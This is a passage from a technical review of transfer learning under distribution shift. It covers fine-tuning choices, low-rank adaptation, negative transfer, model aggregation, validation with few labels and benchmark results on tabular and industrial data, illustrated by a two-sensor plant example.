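for each set of weights in the network and gives a higher learning rate to those with larger ratios. It averaged 80.7 percent, slightly better than fine-tuning everything but worse than trying every block. The second rule freezes layers whose gradients vary too much from one example to the next. It did worse than full fine-tuning on five of the seven datasets. On one, where the researchers had reversed the order of the class labels, it reached only 17 percent, compared with 86 percent for full fine-tuning.

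A later test without distribution shift was also discouraging. In *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, Pasichnyk (2026) used gradients on misclassified images to choose three of a network's seven layer groups for retraining, and this choice ranked 11th of the 35 possible. The groups with the smallest gradients were reliably bad choices for retraining, so gradients may be more useful for ruling layers out than for choosing them.

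### How full fine-tuning can damage good features

Fine-tuning can also harm predictions for inputs that the new labels don't cover. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to how training updates the early layers.

Suppose, for example, that the target is y = 2u + 2w, where u is load and w is air temperature, both measured as differences from their usual values. A pretrained network supplies the feature z = u + w, and the last layer multiplies it by a weight that starts at zero. All the new labels come from days when the temperature was at its usual value, so w = 0.

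- If the engineer fits only the last layer, its weight becomes 2. The prediction is 2u + 2w, which is right at any temperature.
- If the engineer trains both layers together in very small steps, the last weight rises and so does the weight of u inside the feature. The weight of w never changes, because w is zero in every training record. Training ends with z = 1.60u + w and a last weight of 1.25, so the prediction is 2u + 1.25w.

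Both models fit the labelled records perfectly, but on a day when w = 2, the fully fine-tuned model's prediction is 1.5 too low. Kumar and colleagues recommend fitting the last layer first and then fine-tuning everything. In this example, fitting the last layer removes all the error, so the fine-tuning changes nothing.

They compared the three approaches on ten image shifts. They fine-tuned each network on one dataset and tested it on new images from the same source and on images from a different source. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

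| Method | Same source as the fine-tuning data | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all layers | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Fit the last layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Fit the last layer, then fine-tune all | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The first column is for the condition that supplied the labels, and the second is for the condition that comes next. An engineer who refits a model on spring data and tests it on more spring data would see only the results in the first column, where full fine-tuning looks better than fitting the last layer alone.

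Stopping training early did not solve the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point using the shifted test images, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3 percent accuracy, compared with 67.1 percent for last-layer fitting. Full fine-tuning did beat last-layer fitting on the two shifts where the new images closely resembled the old ones. It also did better when the pretrained features were of lower quality, because they needed to change.

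The fine-tuning datasets in these experiments had at least 20,000 images, so a shortage of labels does not explain the damage. The mechanism depends on a last layer that starts from random or zero weights, so the distortion should usually be smaller for a reference predictor whose last layer is already trained to predict the right quantity. But Lee and colleagues prove that a similar problem can occur with a trained last layer when the new condition adds directions of variation that the source data lacked. With few labels, full fine-tuning changes the last layer to fit the new directions, which spoils predictions along old directions that the labels don't cover. Training only the first layer avoids this in their example.

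### Low-rank updates and pretrained models

Instead of choosing layers, an engineer can limit how far each layer moves. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a layer's weight matrix W and adds a correction,

W + U·V,

where U has only r columns and V only r rows. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a correction of rank r = 8 has 16,000 trainable parameters instead of a million. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) combines this with the choice of layers in models that control robots, by giving each region of the network its own rank and freezing some regions entirely.

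Limiting the update helps preserve a model's earlier performance, which matters if a plant will return to its old operating condition. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a language model on several tasks in succession. Full fine-tuning reduced performance on earlier tasks by an average of 19.9 points, while low-rank updates reduced it by only 0.6 points. However, the model with low-rank updates learned the tasks less well, so its final average accuracy was 59.5 percent, compared with 64.5 percent for full fine-tuning.

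Low-rank updates have also done well in some forecasting tests. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) adapted Chronos, a forecasting model pretrained on a large collection of time series, to building data. Fine-tuning cut some errors by more than half. Low-rank updates mostly beat full fine-tuning, and a rank of 4 did about as well as 64. In *Multi-Scale Finetuning for Encoder-based Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), last-layer fitting, low-rank updates and full fine-tuning of one pretrained model gave errors mostly within 5 percent of one another.

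A broader comparison gives less reason to refit such models at all. In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) tested pretrained forecasting models on 30 datasets, including electricity use, traffic and hospital records. When all the training data was used, the best model with low-rank updates had an error more than 5 percent lower than the best untouched model on three datasets and more than 5 percent higher on 11. The worst results were on short series, where the error rose by up to 52 percent. Full fine-tuning beat the untouched models on nine datasets, but it sometimes failed badly with 5 percent of the data or less. On the hospital series, for example, one model's scaled error rose from about 1.2 to more than 20.

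Two features of this comparison favour the untouched models. Each model received the series' recent history as an input, so an untouched model could already respond to current conditions. Jerome and Simon also used fixed training settings and did not use held-out data to decide when to stop training, a check that might have prevented some of the worst failures. The result is still a good reason to include the untouched model among the candidates.

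Models pretrained for tables of data show a similar pattern. Tanna, Seth and colleagues compared six of them in *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), including TabPFN and TabICL, two prior-fitted networks that Nguyen and colleagues monitored with CALD. An operator can add labeled data from the new condition to these models' input examples without refitting any parameters. On datasets with fewer than 1,000 records, full fine-tuning lowered TabPFN's accuracy by about one percentage point and TabICL's from 83 to 67 percent. Fine-tuning helped most on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 records, but only slightly.

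Neither of these studies isolated the effect of a change in operating conditions. *On Finetuning Tabular Foundation Models* (Rubachev, 2025) provides some evidence on this effect. After fine-tuning, a newer version of TabPFN was the most accurate method when the training and test records came from the same distribution, but on datasets that drifted gradually over time it was less stable and earlier methods were still better.

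### When a small refit is too small

When labels are few, refitting only a small number of parameters is the better choice only if the parameters left fixed are close to right. Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, using a network that predicts the airflow around a wing section in place of a slow simulation. They trained it on 254,909 simulations of one family of wing shapes and adapted it with 1,000 simulations of another family. In one version of the new condition, only the shapes changed, which is mainly covariate shift. In the other, the simulations also modelled how smooth flow near the surface turns turbulent. The same shape could then produce a different airflow, which adds concept shift. The table gives the average error in the predicted lift coefficient.

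| What they trained | New shapes | New shapes and new flow model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4951 | 0.3300 |
| A new network, from scratch | 0.0537 | 0.0605 |
| Normalisation and last layer (0.05% of weights) | 0.0566 | 0.0602 |
| Small added layers, with all old weights frozen | 0.0412 | 0.0487 |
| Second half of the network (35% of weights) | 0.0399 | 0.0493 |
| All layers | 0.0387 | 0.0478 |

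Refitting the last layer and the normalisation settings, which rescale the features, was no better than discarding the old network. The existing features were evidently not good enough for a new output layer to combine, unlike those in most of Kumar and colleagues' experiments. However, adding small layers, equal to 5 percent of the network's size, recovered 83 percent of the benefit of full fine-tuning for the new shapes. When Pochinapeddi and colleagues added the same layers to a frozen network with random weights, the error was 0.1117, so the benefit came from the pretrained features.

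The methods ranked much the same under both shifts, so knowing whether the physics had changed would not have helped an engineer choose which layers to refit in this case. The table comes from a single draw of 1,000 simulations, but the gap between the last-layer refit and full fine-tuning is much larger than the variation the team saw between draws. Most plants get far fewer than 1,000 labelled samples from a laboratory, so full fine-tuning had an advantage here it would not have with 20 samples.

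### A power plant model that failed in April

*From Drift to Adaptation to the Failed ML Model* (Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to refit a model in use at a 660-megawatt coal power station. The model is a small neural network that predicts the drop in flue-gas pressure across an air preheater, which uses hot exhaust gas to warm incoming air. Its eight inputs are temperatures and oxygen levels on either side of the preheater.

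They trained one version on two 5-day batches of January data and another on two 8-day batches, then ran both on later data. The plant measures the pressure drop continuously, so the monitor could use the model's actual errors. It signalled an update when the daily average error was more than twice the original test error three times in a row.

This rule detects only large increases in error. Doubling the root-mean-square error means quadrupling the squared error. In the two-sensor example, the hidden change raises the squared error ninefold and would trigger an update, but the sensor offset triples it and would not. The rule tolerates one or two bad days but does not guarantee a false-alarm rate.

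Both versions of the model crossed the limit between 7 and 10 April. By then the inputs had changed a great deal since January. The population stability index, for which 0.2 is a common alarm level, was at least 1.89 for every variable. The correlations between variables had also changed, and the data arrived every eight minutes instead of every ten.

Ashraf and colleagues updated each version with the batch in which it failed and the batch before, using three methods: refitting the last layer, refitting all layers, and combining several models in an ensemble. They then tested the updated models on the rest of April. The table gives the root-mean-square error, with the mean absolute error in brackets.

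| Update | 5-day batches | 8-day batches |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.0400 (0.0321) | 0.0537 (0.0438) |
| All layers | 0.0674 (0.0563) | 0.0384 (0.0315) |
| Ensemble | 0.0564 (0.0414) | 0.0652 (0.0541) |
| Original model on its January test data | 0.0381 | 0.0385 |

The paper's abstract and conclusion recommend the ensemble for 5-day batches, but in its results the last-layer update did better on both measures, and the ensemble's root-mean-square error was 41 percent higher. With 8-day batches, updating all layers was clearly best, as the paper concludes, and the ensemble was the worst of the three. The best update in each column brought the error back close to its January level.

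We would expect this pattern from the two-sensor calculation, with a small refit doing better on less data and a full refit on more. But at one reading every eight minutes, two 5-day batches contain about 1,800 readings and two 8-day batches about 2,880, an increase of only 60 percent. It would be surprising if that increase alone cut the error of the all-layer update by 43 percent while raising that of the last-layer update by 34 percent. The longer batches may have covered more of the plant's load cycle, or the result may be partly due to chance, since the comparison covers a single failure at one plant. Ashraf and colleagues also give no error for a simple bias update over the same days in April, so we can't tell from their results whether any weights beyond the constant needed refitting.

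## How many labels does it take to choose what to transfer, and when is it better to transfer nothing?

An engineer with several candidate models for a new condition has to choose one, usually with the same few labels available for refitting. Suppose the sensor offset has just occurred in the two-sensor plant. The old predictor, x1 + 0.5·x2, now has a mean squared error of 1.5, while 2·x1 still has 1.0. The engineer doesn't know these figures, so the obvious approach is to compute both predictors' squared errors on n labelled readings and keep the one with the lower average.

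### The chance of picking the worse predictor

On a single reading, the old predictor's squared error exceeds that of 2·x1 by

(0.5·(e − h) − 1)² − e²,

which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.87. The average over n readings has a standard deviation of 1.87/√n. By a normal approximation, the engineer picks the worse predictor about one time in five with 10 labels and 3 percent of the time with 50. Reducing the chance to 5 percent takes 38 labels.

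The table repeats the calculation with ten labels for offsets of different sizes. The last column is the chance of a wrong pick multiplied by the extra error a wrong pick causes.

| Offset in x2 | Error of x1 + 0.5·x2 | Error of 2·x1 | Chance of a wrong pick | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 29% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 20% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1.00 | 1% | 0.02 |
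| 4 | 4.50 | 1.00 | under 0.1% | under 0.01 |

Choosing the wrong predictor adds the most error on average when the offset is moderate. A few labels are enough to reveal a large offset, and at an offset of about 1.4 the two predictors are equally good, so the choice between them doesn't affect the error.

However, in this example the engineer does better by using the same ten labels to correct the constant in x1 + 0.5·x2 than by using them to choose between the two original predictors. The correction gives an expected error of 0.55, whatever the size of the offset, while even a perfect choice would leave an error of 1.0.

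### Negative transfer

The engineer could also ignore the source condition and fit a new model to the target labels alone. Transfer is harmful if it does worse than that. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) defines this for a particular learning method A. Let D_S be the source data and D_T the labelled target data. *Negative transfer* occurs when

R_T(A(D_S, D_T)) > R_T(A(∅, D_T)),

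where the right-hand side is the risk of the same method without the source data. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) uses the difference between the two sides, the negative transfer gap, to measure how severe the harm is. The definition has to name a method because otherwise a method that transfers nothing useful could count as a case of negative transfer merely by being a poor learner.

Whether transfer is negative also depends on the number of labels. The table gives expected squared errors after the sensor offset. The target-only model fits both slopes and the constant by least squares.

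| Labels | Old predictor, unchanged | 2·x1 | Old slopes, new constant | Target-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.17 |
| 7 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

With five labels, even keeping the predictor unchanged is better than starting again. Keeping it unchanged becomes negative transfer with six or more labels, and keeping 2·x1 does with seven or more. Keeping the old slopes and refitting the constant never becomes negative transfer here, because the slopes are right. After the slope change described earlier, it would become negative transfer with nine or more labels.

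Transferring nothing is better when the transferred part would cause more error than estimating that part from the available labels. The engineer knows neither error in advance, so a natural safeguard is to include the target-only model among the candidates. This works only if the engineer can identify the best candidate from the labels.

### Why some choices need far more labels

The number of labels needed to tell which of two predictors is better depends on the difference between their errors and on how far apart their predictions are. Suppose the best possible predictor has an error of 0.5, as in the two-sensor example.

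- One candidate is the best predictor, and the other predicts 0.2 too high. Their errors are 0.50 and 0.54. The engineer needs about 135 labels to pick the better one 95 percent of the time.
- One candidate predicts 1 too high, and the other predicts 1.02 too low. Their errors are 1.50 and 1.54. The same reliability now takes about 13,500 labels.

The errors differ by 0.04 in both cases, but the predictions are ten times further apart when both candidates are poor. This makes the difference between their squared errors ten times noisier, so the engineer needs a hundred times as many labels.

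If one of two candidates is close to the best possible predictor, n labels can be enough to tell them apart when their errors differ by an amount of order 1/n. If neither is close, the difference may have to be of order 1/√n. With 100 labels, ignoring constants, these differences are 0.01 and 0.1.

Averaging the candidates avoids much of this cost. For squared error,

error of the average = average of the two errors − ¼ · (mean squared gap between the predictions).

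If one candidate is 1 too high and the other is 1.02 too low, their average is 0.01 too low and has an error of 0.5001. Averaging helps most when the candidates are far apart and about equally good, which is also when choosing between them is hardest. After the sensor offset, the plain average of x1 + 0.5·x2 and 2·x1 has an error of 0.875, which is lower than the error of either predictor alone, and averaging them takes no labels.

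Statisticians call such methods *aggregation*. A simple version, exponential weighting, gives each candidate a weight proportional to

exp(−n · (average squared error on the n labels)/β),

where β controls how quickly the weights respond to the errors. With ten labels and β = 2, a candidate whose measured error is 0.5 higher than its rival's gets 8 percent of the weight. If the measured errors are equal, each gets half. Another version, STAR, finds the candidate with the lowest measured error, then searches the straight lines between it and every other candidate for the mixture that fits the labels best. With M candidates, good aggregation methods have an error at most of order log(M)/n above that of the best candidate. For picking a single candidate, the general guarantee is only √(log(M)/n).

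### Risk margins between candidate feature sets

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, used aggregation to choose which features to transfer. They start with a list of feature sets that might be invariant, such as those that passed tests across several source conditions, and add the set of all features. For each set, they fit a linear regression to the source data. The *risk margin* of a candidate is

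Δ = (its risk in the target condition) − (the risk of the best candidate there).

Their procedure splits the target labels into two halves and then works as follows:

- Guard against negative transfer: Fit a target-only regression to the first half of the labels. Keep only the candidates whose predictions differ from it by a mean square of at most order d/n, where d is the number of features. This is roughly the error that the target-only model could have from sampling alone. If no candidate remains, use the target-only model.
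- Aggregate: Combine the remaining candidates using the second half.
- Refine: Discard candidates whose predictions differ from the aggregate by more than order log(M)/n, where M is now the number still on the list. Aggregate again, and repeat until no more candidates drop out. If all of them would drop out at once, use the one closest to the aggregate.

Kostin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the result has an excess error of at most order d/n, the usual rate for target-only regression. It also matches the best candidate if every other candidate has a margin of at least order log(M)/n. This second guarantee requires a lot of source data, limited covariate shift, and a best candidate whose excess error is small compared with the margins.

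This result is most useful when an operator wants high accuracy. A target-only regression needs about d/ε labels to bring its excess error down to ε. If one of the source-trained candidates is already that accurate and the margins are large, the number of labels needed does not depend on ε, though it must still be at least roughly proportional to d. A plant with 50 sensors and 20 labels would have too few labels to fit the target-only regression in the first step.

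No method can do much better when the margins are small. For two candidates and unlimited source data, Kostin and colleagues prove that if n is below a constant times 1/Δ, then in some cases any method that picks one candidate has a fixed chance of picking the worse one. Even a method that can return any predictor has, in some cases, a fixed chance of an excess error of at least Δ/8. These lower bounds cover only two candidates, and whether the log(M) factor is necessary remains open.

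In an example from the paper, the target has two causes and two effects. Both causes and one of the effects shift by an amount t in the new condition. A source model that uses all four features has an error of 1/3 + t²/9. A model that uses only the two causes has an error of 1, and adding the undisturbed effect lowers it to 1/2. As in the two-sensor table, moderate shifts cause the most trouble. At such shifts, the procedure could not reliably reject the unstable candidates with four labels, and its error was higher when the list of candidates was longer. It did much better with eight labels. When the shift was large, it reached an error of about 1/2 even with all 16 feature subsets on the list.

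Knowledge about invariance therefore helps by shortening the list of candidates, and it matters most when the shift is too small to reveal which candidates are bad. However, the list in this example omits the simple option of correcting the four-feature model. The shift only adds a constant error of t/3 to that model, so averaging its errors on eight labels and subtracting the average would give an expected error of 0.375, lower than that of any invariant set.

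### Tests on a light tunnel, photographs and genes

Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on sensor readings from the light tunnel that Goddard and Xiang also used. They predicted one light sensor's reading, with nine variables in the model. The source data were 10,000 readings from each of three conditions, and the target condition was a new intervention that strongly changed the data. The candidates were all the feature sets that passed an invariance test across the source conditions. They measured errors on 6,000 other target readings and averaged the errors over 50 draws of the labels.

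The model fitted to all the source data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression, which is designed to withstand shifts of limited size, and then by a model that used only the features shared by every set that passed. The new procedure had a low error with few labels. With more labels, it also did better than picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target labels.

Another test was to predict the brightness of the tunnel's lamp from photographs. The researchers fed the photographs to CLIP, a pretrained image network, and trained only a linear output layer. Three training methods and seven combinations of three source conditions gave 21 candidates. Picking the candidate with the lowest validation error led to negative transfer, even though the target-only model was among the candidates. Of the methods that used target labels, only the new procedure had an error that stayed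 close to that of the best source candidate or the target-only model, whichever was better. These results are averages over only five runs.

When the team predicted one gene's activity in human cells from the activity of nine others, no feature set passed the invariance tests, probably because many unmeasured genes affected the measured ones. They therefore used all 512 subsets of the nine genes as candidates, with 5 to 60 target labels. Only 62 target samples were left for measuring errors, so this experiment can rank the methods only roughly.

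Two constants control how readily the procedure rejects candidates. In their experiments, Kostin and colleagues set both using a noise estimate based on the few target labels, and they acknowledge that this choice may not meet the theorem's conditions. They also used exponential weighting, which achieves the log(M)/n rate on average but not always with the high probability the theorem requires.

### What source data are worth in target labels

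In *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) studied a more general version of the choice between source and target data. They mostly assume that the same classifier is best in both conditions, and ask how accurate any method can be with a given number of labels from each. They found that, in the worst case, combining source and target data improves on training with the better of the two alone by at most a constant factor.

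How much the source data are worth depends on a number ρ, the *transfer exponent*. It is the smallest number for which

(excess error in the target condition)^ρ ≤ C · (excess error in the source condition)

holds for every classifier of the permitted kind, with some constant C. If both conditions are equally noisy, n source labels are worth about n^(1/ρ) target labels, as *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) also explains.

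For example, suppose a machine is faulty when a sensor reading exceeds an unknown cut-off. Target readings are spread evenly around the cut-off, but on one side the density of source readings falls steadily to zero at the cut-off. Then ρ = 2, and 10,000 source labels are about as useful as 100 target labels, because the closest reading on that side is about 0.01 from the cut-off in both sets. For transfer from target to source, ρ = 1. Source labels can also be more useful than target labels, for instance if they come from a laboratory with less noise.

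Nobody knows ρ in advance, so an engineer may use held-out labels to choose between the two models. This can lose much of the benefit of the source data. Suppose the source classifier's error rate is 0.1 points above the best possible and the target-only classifier's is 2 points above it, and they disagree on 10 percent of machines. With 100 held-out labels, the engineer picks the target-only classifier about 27 percent of the time. The chosen classifier's excess error then averages 0.6 points, six times that of the source classifier.

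Hanneke and Kpotufe's alternative is to use the target labels to rule out classifiers that are distinguishably worse than the best one, then choose the remaining classifier with the lowest error on the source data. This achieves nearly the best possible rate without knowledge of ρ. If the source data are misleading, the result is still about as good as training on the target labels alone. They also give a rule for buying source and target labels at different prices, which is to spend gradually more on both until one set is sufficient. This costs little more, in order of magnitude, than buying only the cheaper sufficient set. They describe these procedures as theoretical.

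Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, identify when combining source and target data improves the rate. This can happen if several classifiers fit the source data equally well but some rely on a feature that fails in the target condition, such as the background colour of a photograph. A few target labels rule those out, and the source data then determine the rest. Ordinary linear regression never gains in this way. The paper also shows that choosing by cross-validation and training on the pooled data can each fail to achieve even the better of the two separate rates.

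Hanneke and Kpotufe's result for linear regression does not assume any knowledge of which parameters have changed. It is therefore consistent with the two-sensor example, where the old slopes with a new constant beat both the source model and the target-only model. In that example, an engineer who knows that only the constant is wrong has to estimate one parameter instead of three, and the reduction would be much greater with a hundred sensors.

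### Screening and weighting sources

A company may have data from several plants, only some of which resemble the new one. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, screen such sources by their effect on target predictions. Their method covers linear, logistic and similar regressions with more features than labels:

- Split the target labels into three parts. Fit a lasso regression to two of them and measure its loss on the third. Do this three times and average the losses to get L₀.
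- For each source k, repeat the process with that source's data added to the two parts used for fitting. Call the average loss L_k.
- Keep source k if L_k − L₀ ≤ C₀ · max(σ, 0.01), where σ is the standard deviation of the three target-only losses and C₀ is a constant.
- Fit one model to the target labels and all the sources kept, then use the target labels to estimate a correction to its coefficients.

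Tian and Feng prove that the screen finds the right sources with high probability if the data sets are large enough and the bad sources differ enough from the target. In simulations with ten sources, 2,000 features and 200 records from each condition, using every source was worse than using none when only a few were similar to the target. With screening, the error was close to that of a method given the right sources in advance. *Transfer learning for high-dimensional Factor-augmented sparse linear model* (2025) adapts the same three-part screen to data in which a few hidden factors drive many features.

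The screen accepts worse sources when labels are scarce, which is when a bad source does the most harm. Suppose the target-only model's error is 0.5 and C₀ = 1. With 300 labels, σ is about 0.07, so the screen rejects a source that raises the error by 0.2. With nine labels, each loss is an average of three squared errors and σ is about 0.4, so the same source passes. An engineer with few labels could set C₀ to zero or below, but would then reject more of the useful sources.

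The screen can also reject a source that needs only a small correction, because it measures each source's effect before the correction step. After the sensor offset, a model fitted to plenty of source data and a few target labels still has an error close to 1.5. With enough labels, the screen would reject that source, although correcting one constant makes it very useful.

Engineers can also weight individual source records by their estimated relevance instead of accepting or rejecting a whole source. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* proposes a gate that does this with a classifier that distinguishes old data from new, like those used for monitoring. In the paper's tests, the gate improved several existing transfer methods and largely avoided negative transfer.

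Relevance has to take the target value into account if P(Y given X) may have changed. In the two-sensor example, the ideal weight for a source record after the offset is

P_T(x, y)/P_S(x, y) = exp(2·(x2 − y) − 2).

This favours source records in which x2 happened to read about 2 too high. There are few of these, so 1,000 weighted source records are worth only about 18 equally weighted ones. The engineer would also have to estimate the weights from a handful of target labels. If the engineer knew the weights exactly, they would also know the offset, and could subtract it and use all 1,000 records.

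### Splitting a few labels between fitting and checking

Candidates that have used the target labels, such as the old slopes with a new constant, need other labels for a fair check. With ten labels, setting half aside leaves only five for fitting. This makes flexible models look worse than they would be with all the labels, as the expected errors after the sensor offset show:

| Labels used for fitting | Old slopes, new constant | Target-only model | 2·x1 |
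|---|---|---|---|
| 5, with 5 for checking | 0.60 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 9, leaving one out | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All 10, no check | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

If the ten labels are split in half and the target-only model is fitted to one half, it looks worse than 2·x1, although it would be better if fitted to all ten. The guard against negative transfer in Kostin and colleagues' procedure has this problem in theory, because it falls back on a model fitted to half the labels. In their experiments, they used a fallback model fitted to all the labels.

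Leave-one-out validation removes most of the distortion. The engineer fits each candidate to nine labels, checks it on the tenth, and repeats this until each label has been held out once. She then refits the winner to all ten. Leave-one-out validation also makes the choice more reliable, because all ten labels contribute to the comparison. By a normal approximation, the chance of preferring 2·x1 to the old slopes with a new constant is about 25 percent with a half split and 13 percent with leave-one-out.

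Both methods tend to underestimate the winner's error, because a candidate can win partly by luck on those labels. If 20 candidates all have a true error of 1.0 and make independent mistakes, the lowest error measured on ten labels will typically be about 0.35. Nested validation corrects this by leaving out each of the ten labels in turn, running the entire selection on the other nine, and testing the selected model on the one left out. The average error over the ten tests estimates the error of the whole process of choosing and fitting.

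Nested validation does not improve the choice, and its error estimate is still noisy. Even for a single fixed predictor with normally distributed errors, a mean squared error measured on ten labels has a standard error of about 45 percent of its true value. Kostin and colleagues' lower bounds apply to any form of validation, so splitting the same labels differently can't reliably distinguish candidates when the margins between them are too small.

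Validation can also mislead when labelled readings are close together in time. Leaving out one of the flow facility's 200 labels, for example, would still leave the labels from a second before and after in the training data, so a model could score well by fitting conditions that lasted only a few minutes. Leaving out longer blocks of time is a stricter test, but it can't make up for labels that cover too few conditions.

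## When has transfer helped or failed on real data?

An engineer facing a new condition can keep the source model, drop its unstable features, refit part of it or start again. The largest benchmarks of these choices on real data use tabular records about people and traffic, with states, cities, years or hospitals as the operating conditions. In these data, a change in P(Y given X) explains most of the severe losses of accuracy. Without target labels, no method has reliably beaten an ordinary model trained on all the features.

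### How often the relation to the target changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, compared 22 learning methods on five datasets from the US census and traffic records. They trained each method in one place or period and tested it in another. They then used Cai and colleagues' method to split each fall in accuracy between the change in the inputs and the change in P(Y given X). Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of conditions. In 87 percent of those pairs, the changed relation explained over half of the fall. (The paper's introduction puts the figure at 80 percent.)

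The table covers seven pairs they studied closely. The losses are for XGBoost, a tree-based model. The last column gives the share of variation in target accuracy that source accuracy explains, across all methods and settings.

| Prediction | Source and target | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share of loss from changed relation | Variation explained by source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
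| Recent change of address | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Severe traffic accident | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
| Public health insurance | New York in 2010 and 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger and older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

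The inputs account for most of the loss only in the last two rows, and the researchers created the last shift by resampling people according to age. In those two, models that were more accurate in the source condition were usually more accurate in the target condition too, so an engineer could have ranked the candidates without target labels. Source accuracy was a much weaker guide to target accuracy in the other five.

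The 169 pairs come from only five datasets, so they amount to far fewer than 169 independent tests. The split may understate concept shift, because it counts all errors on entirely new inputs as effects of the change in inputs.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are the main cause. A photograph contains nearly everything needed to name the object in it, but a census record leaves out local economic conditions. Plant data can also leave out relevant variables such as fuel composition, although this study included no industrial data.

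Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, found that source and target accuracy tended to rise together more consistently across 15 prediction tasks. The two studies' results probably differ partly because Liu and colleagues chose their seven pairs to cover a wide range of concept shifts.

### Robust training, extra labels and extra features

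Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model to minimise its worst loss over a range of distributions close to the training distribution. In the seven pairs above, DRO methods were competitive in three and did worse in the other four. Tree-based models were among the most accurate in six of the seven, but they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other models. Methods that rebalance groups in the training data did no better than the XGBoost model they were built on.

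In TableShift, robust methods narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy, but they also lowered source accuracy. A small gap is therefore not a good goal in itself. Even a model that always predicts the more common class can have almost no gap.

Extra information about the target condition helped more than a change of algorithm. Liu and colleagues trained five types of model on 20,000 Californians and then added 250 labelled records from Puerto Rico. They first looked for the kinds of people for whom the relation had changed most:

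- Fit one model to source records and another to target records, weighting both toward inputs that are common in both places.
- Measure how much the two models' predictions differ for each person.
- Fit a shallow decision tree to those differences, so that its branches describe the groups with the largest gaps.

The tree identified college-educated people in fields such as business and education. Taking the 250 extra records from this group improved accuracy more than taking them at random. A plant engineer could concentrate laboratory samples at the loads where the old and new relations differ most. But finding the group also requires labelled target records, and the researchers had about 4,000 records from after deployment. An engineer with only 250 labels would find the group less reliably and have fewer left for training.

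The researchers suspected from the occupations in this group that language might matter, so they added each person's English proficiency to the features. This reduced the loss of accuracy in Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1 without a new algorithm. The same feature made no significant difference in South Dakota, so a feature that helps with one transfer may not help with another.

### Do causal features transfer better?

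According to the theory of invariant features, a model that uses only the causes of the target should withstand large changes in everything else. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, training without labels from the target domain.

For each task, they consulted published research and sorted the features by their likely relation to the target. The diabetes task, for example, had 25 features. They classified education and former smoking as causal, and obesity as "arguably causal", because diabetes treatment can also affect weight. They classified high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes contributes to it, as y does to x2 in the two-sensor example.

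Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both the source and target conditions in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. They also lost significantly less accuracy between source and target than the causal models in seven tasks. The causal models lost less in only one task, hospital mortality, where they simply predicted the majority outcome.

This is strong evidence that leaving out features reduces accuracy, but weaker evidence about causation. The causal sets were often tiny, with five of 7,491 features in two of the hospital tasks, and in seven tasks the models trained on them mostly predicted the majority class. The broader "arguably causal" sets allow a fairer comparison. Models trained on these were less accurate than models trained on all the features, or about equally accurate, but in 15 of the 16 tasks their drop in accuracy between conditions was indistinguishable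 from that of the full-feature models.

Other ways of choosing features did not rescue the theory:

- Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones raised target accuracy in all five tasks that had them. On their own, the anti-causal features were no better than a constant prediction in the source condition and did extremely badly in two target conditions.
- Peters and colleagues' invariance test selected any features in only one of the six tasks where the researchers applied it.
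- Training methods designed to find invariant relations, such as invariant risk minimisation, never improved on ordinary models with the arguably causal features in the eight tasks that allowed the comparison.
- Of 500 random feature subsets per task, none clearly beat the full set except in one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. The winning subsets there left out the skill being tested, which is plainly a cause of the answer.

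In the two-sensor example, which predictor is more accurate depends on which mechanism changes. The predictor that uses only x1, the cause of y, is more accurate than the one that uses both sensors after the sensor offset, but less accurate after a real rise of 2 in y. It is also less accurate if the effect of x1 on y grows from 2 to 3, with a mean squared error of 2.0 compared with 0.75. When the process that generates y changes, x2 reflects part of the change and x1 does not.

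### Why all the features often win

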